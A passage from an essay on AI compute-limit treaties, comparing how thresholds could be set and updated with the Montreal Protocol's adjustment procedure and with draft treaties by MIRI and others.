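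Negotiators could set a different percentage for each country, as the naval powers set different tonnages. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, limits of 5 per cent for the United States and 45 per cent for China would give both the same amount of research compute. But if the true ratio were 18 to one, perhaps because American companies had undeclared chips, the United States would have twice as much research compute as China. An absolute limit in chip-hours would not depend on the totals, although inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

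### Changing the limits without a new treaty

Most treaty changes bind only the countries that ratify them, and ratification can take years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls gases that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure for changing its numbers. The protocol measures each gas by multiplying its weight by its ozone-depleting potential, which is 1 for the refrigerant CFC-11 and 10 for the fire-extinguishing gas halon 1301. The parties can adjust these potentials and the timetable for reductions. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

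The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. Adding a new gas, however, requires an amendment and ratification. An AI treaty could similarly let the parties adjust a FLOP limit or a chip's conversion ratio by vote, but require an amendment to replace FLOP with loss or test scores.

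The analogy with CFCs is weaker on motive. Chemists could openly study a gas's effect on ozone, and no country expected to gain a military lead by keeping its CFCs. If AI methods improve, the party with the best secret methods gains from leaving the limit unchanged, and may be the only one that knows the limit is too high.

MIRI's draft allows the head of the Technical Body to change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. Either could therefore keep a limit that had become too loose, or refuse to relax one that mainly hurt its rival. The same veto applies to the approved list.

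*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no veto, so no single country can block an update. A council of 15 members decides by majority if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change a threshold against the wishes of both leading AI powers. A powerful country might therefore refuse to join such a treaty, or leave after losing an important vote.

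A third possibility is to write the reductions into the treaty, so that the limit falls each year unless the parties agree to stop. A country that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade the others. The rate is hard to choose. If the limit fell threefold a year from 10^24 FLOP, it would reach 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. If methods improved 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han estimate, that much compute would then achieve only what 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP did at the start, so the limit would be seven times too strict. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would be 37 times too loose. Regular tests of the best known methods could correct the schedule, but only for methods that the parties disclose.

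Advance notice of a lower limit also gives a party time to exploit the old one. A thousand H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in about four weeks, so a developer could complete six runs of that size during a six-month notice period like the Montreal Protocol's. The treaty could apply the new limit to unfinished runs and let urgent changes take effect without notice, as MIRI's draft allows. AI Futures Project expects that companies under a share limit might generate training data to use later.

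A party that has limited research to 20 per cent of its compute while continuing to buy chips can also withdraw from the agreement and immediately increase its research compute fivefold. AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder" and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in response. Judging by its name, this would allow each side to destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapsed.
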